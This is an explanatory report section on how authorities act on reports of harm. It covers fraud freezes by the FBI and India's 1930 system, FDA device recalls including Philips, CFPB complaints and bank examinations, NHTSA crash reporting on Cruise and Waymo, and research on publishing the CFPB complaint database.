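| Freeze cases in 2025 | Cases | Money stolen | Money frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

(The international sum stolen is the total minus the domestic figure.)

The FBI's 58% is a share of the money in cases that its team chose to take on. Victims reported losses of $20.877 billion to IC3 that year, and the team froze 3.3% of that. The average freeze case involved about $298,000, roughly 14 times the average loss per complaint, so 58% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of success for someone who has lost $2,000. The FBI still asks people to report losses of any size.

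The 3.3% figure understates the team's performance a little. It leaves out payments that banks recalled without the FBI's help. It also counts $11.4 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency, which a thief can hold without a bank account that could be frozen. Excluding those losses raises the share to about 7%, though this is a rough estimate because some cryptocurrency frauds begin with an ordinary bank transfer.

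A freeze can also protect people who haven't reported anything yet. In March 2025 an older victim in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account while buying a property, and the team got the account frozen. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, which knew about the earlier freeze, contacted the city's bank to check the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

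### How much difference an hour makes

The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", but it publishes one success rate for all its freezes, without separating victims who reported within an hour from those who waited a week. India's published totals don't separate early reports from late ones either. It is therefore unclear how much early reporting improves the success rate.

Suppose $100,000 reaches a thief's account at noon and the thief moves $10,000 out every hour. The victim notices at 2 p.m. and reports it at once. If the bank freezes the account at 3 p.m., it saves $70,000. If the report waits in a queue until 10 p.m., all the money is gone. The amount saved depends on the total time from payment to freeze, and the agency controls a good part of that time. Report Fraud takes an average of 5.25 days to send a viable case to a police force, which may be quick enough for an investigation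 but would be far too slow to stop a payment.

A single phone call may also not be enough. According to the FBI, thieves who take over a victim's bank account may send 50 or more payments at the same time to accounts at several banks.

### India's 1930 helpline

India has tried to cut the delay by connecting police and banks through one system. A victim calls 1930 or uses the national cybercrime portal, and the complaint automatically enters the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System. The Ministry of Finance's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026) explains that police can then trace the payment from bank to bank and place a lien on it, which stops the account holder from moving the disputed sum.

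Between 2021 and 2025, victims made more than 6.58 million complaints about losses of ₹550.5 billion, and the authorities put ₹81.9 billion (about 15%) on hold, according to *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021* (Ranjan, 2026). By July 2026, the total "saved" had reached ₹111.6 billion, across 3.28 million complaints. Dividing this newer total by the losses up to 2025 would give 20%, but that would count six extra months of savings without the losses from those months.

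India's 15% is much higher than the FBI's 3.3%, or even 7%. One likely reason is that every financial complaint in India, even a small one (the average loss was about ₹84,000, or roughly $1,000), enters the system connected to the banks, while the FBI's team selects its cases. The comparison doesn't show which system works better, because victims in the two countries pay in different ways and the Indian totals may include freezes that American banks would make on their own.

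Banks can also use the reports to block later payments. Since September 2024, Indian authorities and banks have shared a registry of suspects and of mule accounts, which thieves use to receive and pass on stolen money. Outlook Money's *Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that the government credits the registry with blocking transactions worth ₹257 billion, more than twice the sum saved through complaints. Sharma's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* (2026) put the figure at only ₹90.6 billion in February 2026. A blocked transaction isn't necessarily a prevented loss, since a thief may retry the same payment and some blocked payments may be legitimate.

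### Getting the money back

India launched its Money Restoration Module in 2026 so that victims could apply online for a refund of money that banks had frozen. Free Press Journal's *Relief for cyber scam victims* explains that the module covers only people who reported immediately and whose money was still in the receiving account when the bank froze it.

The *User Manual* for the module shows why refunds take longer than freezes. The bank first checks whether it can match the frozen money to a particular victim. The victim then applies for a refund, and a police officer examines the claim. For sums above ₹50,000, the manual also calls for a formal police case and a court order. The government dropped the court-order requirement for smaller sums in January 2026, according to Singh (2026) in *New MHA SOP eases refunds for cyber fraud cases below ₹50,000*.

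Police in Mumbai blocked ₹182.7 million over two months and found ₹161.8 million of it eligible for refunds. In that time they returned ₹39.7 million to 6,096 victims, according to Apraj's *Mumbai Police Help 6,096 Cyber Fraud Victims Recover ₹3.97 Crore*. That is 22% of the blocked money, and police were still processing the rest. Nationally, the restoration scheme had returned ₹180.5 million in 36,290 cases by August 2026, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams*. This is less than 0.2% of the ₹111.6 billion "saved". The scheme was only a few months old, and some victims had presumably recovered money through the courts before it existed. This is hard to check, as India's central bank told Parliament that it keeps no figures on money frozen or refunded. The government has set no deadline for returning the money.

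Freezing money quickly also means freezing some of the wrong accounts. LiveLaw's *Problem With CFCFRMS* describes account holders whose bank says it can't help and whose investigating officer rarely answers the phone. Even the owner of a mule account may be innocent. In the Missouri case, the FBI learned that the account's owner was the victim of another scam and was following instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

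These mistakes are a better reason to speed up releases than to slow down freezes. A wrongful freeze can seriously harm the account's owner, but it can be lifted a week later, whereas a payment that has left the country is probably gone. India now has an online grievance system covering branches of 69 banks, which should help if officials answer the complaints it receives.

### From report to charge

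Far fewer reports lead to a prosecution, though it is hard to say how few. In 2017-18, British police sent about 40,000 fraud reports to local forces, roughly 15% of the total. The outcomes of those reports varied so much between forces that a national average would mean little.

There is no official charge rate for fraud in the latest year. The Home Office left the usual fraud chapter out of *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) while police moved their data to Report Fraud. For other crimes with a victim, such as theft and violence, 7.3% of the offences recorded in the year had led to a charge or summons by the year's end.

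In a performance report for July to September 2025, the City of London Police compared themselves with a much higher national average for fraud, a "judicial outcome rate" of 19%. A judicial outcome is a result such as a charge or a caution. The 19% can hardly be a share of all reports if forces still receive only about 15% of them. If it is a share of the cases that forces receive, about 3% of all reports end in a judicial outcome (15% of 19%). That estimate combines figures eight years apart, so it only roughly indicates how much the denominator matters.

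Large cases also make the rate fluctuate. When police charge a gang that defrauded 500 people, they may close 500 reports at once. Humphreys reported that the City of London Police's own outcomes were 283% higher in 2024-25 than the year before, largely because of two big investigations.

India has a usable national figure for an earlier stage, the opening of a formal case. Between 2021 and 2025, police opened more than 195,000 cases from the 6.58 million complaints, or about 3%. A case can cover several complaints, so the share of victims whose complaint led to a case may be higher. Opening a case also does not mean that anyone was charged.

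| What the authorities counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US: $679 million frozen (2025) | $1.16 billion in cases the FBI team took on | 58% |
| US: the same $679 million | $20.9 billion in all reported losses | 3.3% |
| India: ₹81.9 billion on hold (2021–25) | ₹550.5 billion in all reported losses | 15% |
| India: 195,000 police cases (2021–25) | 6.58 million complaints | 3% |
| Britain: 40,000 reports sent to forces (2017-18) | 270,000 fraud reports | 15% |

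### Why most reports end without an investigation

The most obvious obstacle is that many of the suspects are abroad. According to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of the cryptocurrency investment scams that cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, often using trafficking victims as forced labour. A police officer in Ohio can't arrest a suspect in Cambodia without help from Cambodian police, who have their own priorities and may have no local victims to answer to.

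The loss in a single case is often too small to justify that effort. Losses in phishing and spoofing complaints to IC3 averaged about $1,100 in 2025. A detective's time could easily cost more than that just to get records from two banks, and the records might lead to a money mule who knows nothing about the people in charge. By the time someone reads the report, the thief may have dropped the phone number and taken down the website.

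Police forces don't have enough specialists to make up for this. The head of the City of London Police said that fraud and cybercrime are now nearly half of all crime in Britain, and called for a much faster police response (*Response to fraud must transform faster, warns City of London Police*, Police Professional, 2026). Forces can find suspects when they concentrate on it. During Operation Henhouse, a month-long national campaign in 2026, they made 557 arrests, froze £9 million through court orders and seized another £18.1 million in cash and other assets. Some of those arrests would have happened anyway, and forces may save up cases for a campaign, so the monthly total doesn't show what they could manage all year.

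### Turning many small reports into one large case

A $900 theft is rarely worth an international investigation, but 600 thefts by the same gang may be. Analysts first have to link the reports, usually through a shared bank account, phone number or web address.

Combining complaints from separate victims can lead to arrests, as it did at a call centre in Noida, near Delhi. Its staff allegedly posed as technical support workers and as officials of US agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration. Victims in the US complained separately to IC3, and the FBI used their complaints to attribute more than $48.7 million in losses to one network with over 600 victims. The FBI says this total encouraged India's Central Bureau of Investigation to pursue the network. In December 2025 the Indian agency, working with the FBI, raided the call centre, arrested six people and seized cash and devices.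 Investigators were still tracing the money through bank transfers and cryptocurrency.

The complaints connected the victims and gave a foreign police force a reason to act for people outside its own country. It is unclear whether six arrests hurt the business much, since a call centre can hire new staff and arrests aren't convictions. The FBI counted about 175 arrests in India across 13 joint operations in 2025. In the same year, Americans filed more than 80,000 complaints about the two kinds of fraud that such call centres commit.

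Cases inside the US can grow in the same way. In San Diego, the FBI used IC3 reports to identify over 500 suspected or confirmed victims of a network that targeted older people, with losses above $40 million. More than 100 officers then carried out arrests and searches in November 2025.

Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra have looked for the accounts and SIM cards that fraudsters share, without waiting to find the people running the scams. Their analysts identified 2,717 mule accounts at 57 banks, linked to disputed payments of about ₹125.7 million, or only about ₹46,000 an account. Police opened 803 cases on their own initiative in an operation that began in July 2026, according to The Hitavada's *Mah Police crack down on cybercrime,save Rs 1,700 crore of victims’ money* (2026). Arresting a mule or a SIM card seller doesn't catch the organiser, but police can at least reach these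 suspects, and arresting them may make the next fraud harder to carry out.

Linked reports can help people who don't know that they are victims. In Operation Level Up, FBI and Secret Service agents use IC3 data to find and warn people who are still paying into fake cryptocurrency investments. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025, of whom 78% didn't know that they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. This estimate is less certain than a count of frozen dollars, because it depends on guessing how much each person would have gone on to pay. But agents did stop one man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings, and they didn't have to identify any scammers to do it.

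### Are the portals just for intelligence?

Officials increasingly describe the portals as a way to gather intelligence. The FBI lists IC3's core roles as collection, analysis, referral, coordination and public awareness. The City of London Police tell the public that every report counts because it helps the force understand new threats and can get the victim advice and support.

This description is accurate for most reports. A complaint about a $300 loss to someone using a false name is unlikely to start an investigation, but it may contain the account number that links 40 other complaints. The case for using reports as statistics is weaker because so few victims report.

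Victims can fairly object that many of them report because they want the police to find the thief or get the money back, not to provide intelligence. The intelligence argument also becomes a convenient excuse if nobody uses the intelligence. An agency that relies on it should be able to point to accounts it got closed, victims it warned and cases it built from linked reports. And the argument is wrong for someone who sent money an hour ago, because that report is valuable on its own until the money is moved.

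An honest intake form would therefore begin by asking when and how the victim paid. Anyone who had made a recent bank transfer would see an instruction to call their bank before filling in the rest, and their report would go straight to the people who request freezes. Everyone else could read something like this:

> Most reports do not lead to a police investigation, and you may not hear from us again. We will compare your report with others. If they point to the same people, we may use them to close accounts, warn other victims or build a criminal case. We cannot promise to recover your money.

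Such frankness might discourage some people from sending the small reports that analysts need for linking. An agency could test this by showing the wording to a random half of visitors and comparing how many in each half finish the form. If fewer people finish after seeing the wording, the agency could add a real example of a minor report that helped to catch someone.

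## Acting on reports about regulated companies: recalls, penalties and corrections

A regulator with a report about a faulty drug pump can identify the manufacturer from the label, whereas police with a fraud report usually have to work out who did it. Knowing the company should make it much easier to act on the report, but the company still holds most of the evidence and usually carries out the repair.

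### From a device report to a recall

The FDA can respond to device reports in several ways, which get more forceful down this list:

1. It asks the manufacturer for more information.
2. It inspects the factory, where its staff can read the company's complaint files.
3. It sends a warning letter, which lists violations and asks the company to correct them.
4. It issues a safety notice to doctors, patients or the public.
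5. It asks the company for a recall or, very rarely, orders one. A recall can mean removing a device or correcting it, for example with new software.
6. It goes to court.

FDA staff don't have to follow that order. In 2022 they wrote to health workers about reports that a silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway. Two days later the manufacturer sent customers a notice with new advice, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). That September the FDA put the recall in class I, its category for devices with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. But the manufacturer's response was too weak. Hospitals could keep using the tube until July 2024, when the company told them to stop. By then it had received 77 complaints, some about brain injuries and deaths.

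GAO counted 3,934 recalls between October 2019 and September 2024. The manufacturer had found the problem in 3,788 of them (96%). In another 145, the FDA found it and the manufacturer agreed to a recall. The FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none. Congress gave the FDA the power to order recalls in 1990, and the agency has used it only four times, most recently in 1992.

Reporting could still be useful despite the 96% figure, since manufacturers usually hear about a problem before the FDA does and know that the FDA may see the same reports. The FDA's unused power to require recalls is harder to interpret. Companies may recall devices because they know the FDA could force them to, but the procedure is also slow. The FDA must first find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, then order the company to stop distributing the device and warn users, and then offer a hearing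 before it can require a recall.

The FDA has less control over a voluntary recall than over a mandatory one. The manufacturer writes the plan, including whom to tell and how. FDA staff can recommend changes but can't require them. In one case the manufacturer wanted to change a device's instructions, while the FDA thought hospitals should stop using it. The company gave way after emails and several conference calls. In other cases companies told doctors about a recall and thought that was enough, while the FDA wanted them to tell patients as well.

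### Where Philips and the FDA lost time

The recall of Philips breathing machines with faulty foam shows that a regulator can't act on reports it doesn't receive. The dates below come from FDA's *Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*, Philips, and a timeline by the trade publication MassDevice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 to April 2021 | The FDA receives 30 reports linked to the foam |
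| June 2021 | Philips announces the recall |
| 10 March 2022 | The FDA orders Philips to notify patients |
| July 2022 | After an FDA inspection of the factory, Philips starts settlement talks with the FDA and the Justice Department |
| 9 April 2024 | A court approves a consent decree, a settlement that it can enforce |
| 29 April 2024 | Philips announces a $1.1 billion settlement of US injury claims |

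Only eight of the 30 early reports came from the US, and none of the 30 described an injury or death, according to Medical Design Sourcing, which republished the timeline. An FDA analyst reading them had little reason to worry. Philips withheld thousands of complaints for more than a decade, according to ProPublica.

Most of the delay therefore occurred at Philips before the recall, as complaints built up inside the company for about ten years. Another 34 months passed between the recall and the consent decree. The FDA was slow too, taking nine months to order Philips to inform patients better, but even a much faster FDA could have saved only part of those 34 months.

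Reports rose sharply after the recall. MassDevice reported a total of 105,000 over nearly three years from April 2021, and the think tank CEPR gives 561 reports of deaths by January 2024. These reports don't prove that the foam killed anyone, and publicity about the recall prompted many people to report. Still, the increase suggests that the 30 early reports were a poor measure of how many users had noticed a problem.

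Most of Philips's later costs were not penalties for failing to report. The $1.1 billion went to settle injury and medical monitoring claims. The consent decree required new safeguards and a review of the company's tests on millions of replacement machines, according to ProPublica. It also let some customers choose a payment for a recalled device, which the FDA called a first for such a decree. When CEPR wrote about the case, after GAO published its audit in December 2025, neither Philips Respironics, the subsidiary that made the machines, nor its employees had faced a fine or prison.

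The FDA is most likely to discover withheld complaints by inspecting the company's files. In 2023 an investigator at another manufacturer's site learned that a warming blanket for hypothermia had burned some patients. The company had no proper procedure for deciding what to report and had not reported the burns, so the FDA could not have found them by searching its own database. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December.

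### What happens after a company announces a recall

After announcing a recall, the manufacturer still has to reach every affected hospital or patient, and somebody has to check that the recipients acted. FDA policy provides for two main checks. FDA staff review the manufacturer's progress reports on matters such as how many customers have replied and how many devices have been returned. Staff or contractors may also phone, email or visit a sample of customers to ask whether they received the notice and followed it.

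FDA officials told GAO that they often skip in-person checks and reviews of progress reports because they don't have enough staff. They concentrate on the early stages of recalls and on class I recalls. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the FDA may not know whether a company finished a lower-priority repair.

In the last step, the FDA closes the recall once it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts. Its policy is to do this within three months of the company finishing. GAO counted three months generously as 90 business days and still found that the FDA missed this goal for 74% of recalls. For class I recalls, the FDA took an average of 263 business days, or about a year.

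Closing a recall late isn't necessarily dangerous, since the company may have repaired every device long before. But an industry group told GAO that patients may avoid a useful device because its recall still looks open. The unread progress reports are more worrying, because they could contain evidence that a repair is failing while there is still time to act.

The FDA tried to hire three more recall staff and a contractor after a reorganisation in October 2024. A federal hiring freeze stopped the hires, and the FDA cancelled the contract. It also told GAO that its existing workforce plans were obsolete. GAO recommended that the health department, which oversees the FDA, work out how many people recalls need and whether the FDA should have power over companies' recall plans. The department agreed to the staffing review but said only that it would consider whether the FDA should have the power.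 FDA officials said that more powers might be of little use without the staff to exercise them, although some, such as the power to require clearer recall letters from companies, could reduce the time staff spend negotiating over drafts.

The FDA now warns the public sooner about some potentially high-risk recalls. In November 2024 it began issuing early alerts before it had finished classifying these recalls. In one case it alerted the public three business days after the manufacturer began the recall, whereas in 2024 it took an average of 32 business days just to classify a class I recall.

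### Complaints and bank examinations

A complaint to the CFPB about a bank can get one customer a refund, but the same mistake may have affected thousands of people who never complained. The CFPB can look for those customers by examining the bank. Its examiners can't inspect everything, so they use complaints, along with other information, to choose where to look. A cluster of complaints about one fee also helps them decide which accounts to check during an examination.

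Complaints don't have to prove a violation to be useful in this way. Pluta (2026), who once directed the CFPB's complaints office, argues in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* that ordinary customers can't be expected to know which of the 18 consumer protection laws the bureau enforces might apply. Pluta also notes that the bureau published a complaint's text only after the company confirmed that the person complaining was a real customer. This check gives examiners an account they can look up, though it doesn't confirm the customer's story.

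The threat of an examination can also change how a bank handles complaints. Suppose a bank wrongly charges 10,000 customers $40 each and 200 of them complain. It can refund those 200 for $8,000, or refund everyone for $400,000. If examiners discover that it refunded only the people who complained, it will have to pay the other $392,000 plus a $2 million penalty.

| Invented figures | Chance of discovery: 25% | Chance of discovery: 5% |
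|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of refunding only the 200 who complained | $606,000 | $127,600 |
| Cost of refunding everyone | $400,000 | $400,000 |

A bank that cares only about money will refund everyone if it thinks the chance of discovery is 25%, but only the 200 if it thinks the chance is 5%. The break-even point is about 16%. The example leaves out lawsuits, state regulators and the bank's reputation, all of which would make a full refund more attractive.

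In both columns, every customer who complains gets a refund. A complaint system's results can therefore still look excellent after enforcement has weakened, while 9,800 people miss out on refunds they don't know they are owed. To notice the difference, the CFPB would have to count refunds to customers who hadn't complained.

A 2025 budget law cut the maximum that the CFPB can draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half, and the bureau pays its bank examiners from that money. In August 2026 it also announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, which removes another source of pressure on companies. Consumers can still complain and companies can still answer, but if the bureau does fewer examinations, a complaint is less likely to help other consumers.

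### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Since 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed at the same time while a human driver stays responsible. A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and when the crash ended.

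| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance | Deadline after the company has notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital for treatment | Report | Report | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report | Report | 5 calendar days |
| Airbag deployment | Report | Report | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report | No report | 5 calendar days |
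| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle was alone or hit something | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

The deadline starts when the company receives information about the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if nobody has verified it. This standard is stricter than the FDA's "reasonably suggests" test for device reports. If the company later learns something important, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

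The current rules are looser than the old ones, which required some reports within one day. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency also dropped most duplicate reports and the monthly filings from companies with no crashes. The agency expects about 9,574 reports and updates a year, few enough for people to read, unlike the millions of device reports. Preparing them would take companies 19,208 hours, down from an estimated 31,319 under the old rules. NHTSA plans to turn the temporary order into a permanent regulation.

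NHTSA uses the reports to decide what to investigate, and it says reports on Level 2 systems have already informed numerous investigations. The reports aren't meant for comparing companies' safety, because they don't include how many miles each fleet has driven. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates.

### How Cruise's incomplete reports came to light

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It stopped, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet.

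Cruise reported the crash within a day, as required. It also gave NHTSA a video that included what happened after the impact. But its written report and the follow-up report on 11 October both left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The local news site SFist (2024) reported that NHTSA said it had discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise.

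A narrative written by a company's own staff can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the most important fact. In this case, the regulator corrected the omission simply by obtaining the raw recording and watching it. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask companies to send logs or video with reports of serious crashes, but this works only if the regulator has the staff to examine them.

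Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Its first report was incomplete for 31 days and its second for 23. At the current maximum daily rate, penalties for those days would total about $1.5 million, though NHTSA hasn't said how it set the amount. The consent order also required Cruise to submit a plan for better reporting and to update NHTSA every 90 days on its operations, software changes and known traffic violations. Cruise reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them.

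California's regulators took much stronger action against Cruise. According to Fortune (2024), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the company's licence after saying that its cars endangered the public, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. An agency that issues permits can stop a dangerous service without first proving a defect or calculating a fine.

The crash reports also led to a recall. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 16 October 2023 after it received two reports of Cruise cars hitting pedestrians and found two public accounts of cars driving too close to people in crosswalks. On 7 November, 36 days after the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said the new version would have kept the car still after it hit the pedestrian. NHTSA closed the case in January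 2025, after Cruise had shut down.

### Waymo's school bus repair

If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing but doesn't crash, its operator doesn't have to report it under the order. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had a series of such near misses in 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged that other incidents had very likely occurred. The Austin school district then documented 19 of them.

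Waymo traced the problem to new software. Its cars are supposed to avoid blocking buses, but after the update, the software in some cars wrongly calculated that they were in a school bus's way and should move on. The company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September 2025. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, without any owner having to visit a garage.

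The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up or dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would do so. Waymo refused to suspend service and said that its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December.

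On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November repair had changed how the car's software treated buses, but a human assistant could still give it the wrong answer.

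In November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations under examination happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If NHTSA had required Waymo to report every school bus it passed illegally during the 90 days after the update, those reports would have included the January case, which happened on day 56.

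NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses in general because of the extra work for companies. Declining is reasonable for reports of every hard brake or swerve, but illegally passing a school bus is a specific, serious violation that cameras can record. NHTSA has imposed a similar duty before, requiring Cruise to report its cars' known traffic violations every 90 days.

The order works better when there is a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The company described the child's injuries as minor. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, within the five-day limit. NHTSA opened an investigation that month.

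### Investigators who cannot punish

NHTSA's investigators look mainly for defects that a manufacturer must repair. The NTSB looks more broadly at why an accident happened and what anyone involved could change. It determines a probable cause and makes recommendations to companies, regulators and others, but it can't fine a company or order a recall.

In the Austin case, the remote assistant's mistake matters as much as the car's software. The NTSB might look at the assistant's training, the picture on the screen or the wording of the question. Waymo and the school district are both parties to the investigation, so people who know the technical details of the car and the bus can contribute. As of March 2026, the NTSB was still determining the cause and intended to issue recommendations.

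An independent investigator is useful when the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident, as the NTSB found for the FAA in the 2025 collision near Washington. An agency is unlikely to be the best judge of whether it ignored its own data. But the NTSB depends on others to carry out its advice.

The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a public record of each recommendation and the recipient's response. It can keep a recommendation open while work continues, close it once the recipient has done enough, or close it as unacceptable if the recipient refuses. The US transportation secretary must answer recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days. Recipients don't have to follow the recommendations, but a refusal stays on the record, where journalists, legislators and lawyers can find it after the next accident. A regulator could keep a similar list for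 its recalls, but it should close an item only after checking that the harm has stopped, even if the company says it has finished the work.

### Why some cases moved faster

| Case | Main power over the company | Time taken | Check on the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | FDA inspections and orders, then a court decree | About 10 years of withheld complaints, then 34 months from recall to decree | Decree requires a review of tests on replacement machines |
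| Other device recalls | FDA can order a recall but can't dictate a voluntary recall plan | For class I, about a year from the company finishing to the FDA closing the case | Staff often skip progress reports and in-person checks |
| Cruise | NHTSA investigations and penalties; California's control of permits | 36 days from crash to recall, nearly a year to the penalty | Cruise shut down before NHTSA closed the case |
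| Waymo and school buses | NHTSA investigations and recalls | 44 days from first known case to the start of the repair, nearly a year to the new inquiry | NHTSA is investigating whether it worked |

Regulators had legal power in every case, so it can't explain why some cases moved faster than others. The FDA had authority over Philips throughout the decade in which complaints accumulated. But power does affect what happens once a regulator knows about a problem. Wei and Heim doubt that independent databases of AI incidents, which have no legal power, can do much for accountability beyond making the public aware of harm.

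Cruise and Waymo moved faster than Philips partly because they controlled their fleets and could change the software remotely, whereas Philips had to repair or replace millions of machines in people's homes. Outsiders could also see more easily what had gone wrong with the cars. A camera on a school bus can record a car driving past, but a patient with a cough can't easily connect it to foam inside a machine. An AI company can also change its model centrally, but the public may find the cause of a problem as hard to see as Philips's patients did.

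Deadlines were much stricter for companies than for regulators. A car company that files a crash report a day late can face a penalty, while the FDA misses its own deadline for closing recalls most of the time without consequence. A deadline alone wouldn't help an understaffed agency, and might encourage it to close cases without reviewing them. It would be more useful to set a date for the agency to check the repair and to publish the number of overdue checks, so that legislators can see the effect of a hiring freeze.

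## Publishing reports and what that changes

If a regulator lacks the staff or the will to act on its reports, publishing them may get somebody else to act. Customers can switch to other companies, rivals can compete for their business, and journalists can look for patterns the regulator missed. But publishing reports can also spread unchecked accusations.

The best evidence on this comes from the CFPB's complaint database. By early 2013 the CFPB had been collecting mortgage complaints for more than a year and sending each one to the bank concerned. On 28 March it put them online. The banks and the CFPB already knew what customers had complained about, so the main change was that everyone else could see it too. The database then held 81,680 complaints, 55% of them about mortgages. Each entry gave the bank, the product, the type of problem, the date, the customer's ZIP code and the bank's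 response. Customers' own descriptions, known as narratives, did not appear until 2015.

### Did customers leave?

Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, tested whether borrowers avoided the banks with more complaints. The sample in their 2021 draft covers 118 large banks and 29 million mortgage applications from 2011 to 2015, grouped by bank, county and year.

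A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a bank with many complaints may already have been losing customers. Dou and Roh therefore used a triple-difference design, which they illustrate with two counties in Illinois. In Kendall County, Wells Fargo had many complaints and Bank of America had few, while in McHenry County both had many. The figures below are invented.

| Change in applications after publication | Wells Fargo | Bank of America | Gap |
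|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall (only Wells Fargo has many complaints) | −20% | −6% | −14 points |
| McHenry (both have many complaints) | −16% | −12% | −4 points |

The 4-point gap in McHenry suggests that Wells Fargo was doing worse than its rival for reasons unrelated to local complaints. Subtracting it from the 14-point gap in Kendall leaves 10 points as the effect of publishing the complaints. The subtraction cancels out a housing slump in one county, which would affect both banks there, and a bad year for Wells Fargo across the country, which would show up in both counties.

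In the real data, a bank with one standard deviation (a measure of how much banks typically vary) more complaints per mortgage in a county received 10.5% fewer applications from that county after publication. The fall began in 2014, with no sign of it in the year before publication. Total applications in a county did not change detectably, which suggests borrowers switched from one large bank to another.

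The design can't rule out something else happening to the same banks in the same counties at the same time, such as a local boycott. Dou and Roh looked for signs of this and found that small business lending by the same banks did not fall, and that complaints about credit cards did not predict a drop in mortgage applications. A boycott of mortgages alone would pass both checks, but it would have to match the local pattern of complaints across the country, which seems unlikely.

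Few home buyers can have searched the database themselves, but some probably got the information second-hand, for example from NerdWallet, a comparison website that uses complaints per loan in its ratings of lenders. Applications fell more in states with more consumer groups that supported the database, and in counties with more competing lenders and more high school graduates. White applicants also reacted more than minority applicants to serious complaints. Publication therefore seems to help most where people have alternatives and a way to hear about them, so a regulator can't rely on it to protect everyone.

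Savers may also react. *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure* (Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) studied 722 medium-sized banks from 2010 to 2019, 77 of which the CFPB supervised at some point. Each additional complaint in a quarter was associated with a fall of about 0.2% in uninsured deposits, the money above the limit that the government guarantees if a bank fails. Insured deposits did not change detectably.

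This is much weaker evidence than the mortgage study. The result for total complaints is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The size is also hard to believe. The supervised banks had average uninsured deposits of about $3.2 billion, so 0.2% would mean that a single complaint drove away about $6 million. More probably, some of the banks had problems that caused both complaints and withdrawals. Jou and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing more and less profitable banks, and found no significant difference between them. But profit is a poor measure of how a bank treats people, since a bank that charges unfair fees may be very profitable. The estimate may also include the effects of other changes that happen as a bank's assets pass $10 billion, because the CFPB mainly publishes complaints about banks above that size.

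### Did banks behave better?

Complaints tend to return to normal after a bad month even if nobody does anything, so Dou and Roh measured how quickly this happened before and after publication. Suppose a bank gets 100 more mortgage complaints than usual in one month. Before publication, it would still have had about 44 more than usual the next month, compared with about 37 after publication. The improvement came from banks with above-average numbers of complaints, which had the most to lose from publicity.

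That change is modest and may not be due to better service. News coverage of the database may have prompted short bursts of complaints that would have faded anyway. The effect on mortgage applications had also faded by 2016 and 2017. Dou and Roh think this fits with banks having improved, but they were still measuring complaints as of March 2013, and borrowers may have stopped caring about old ones.

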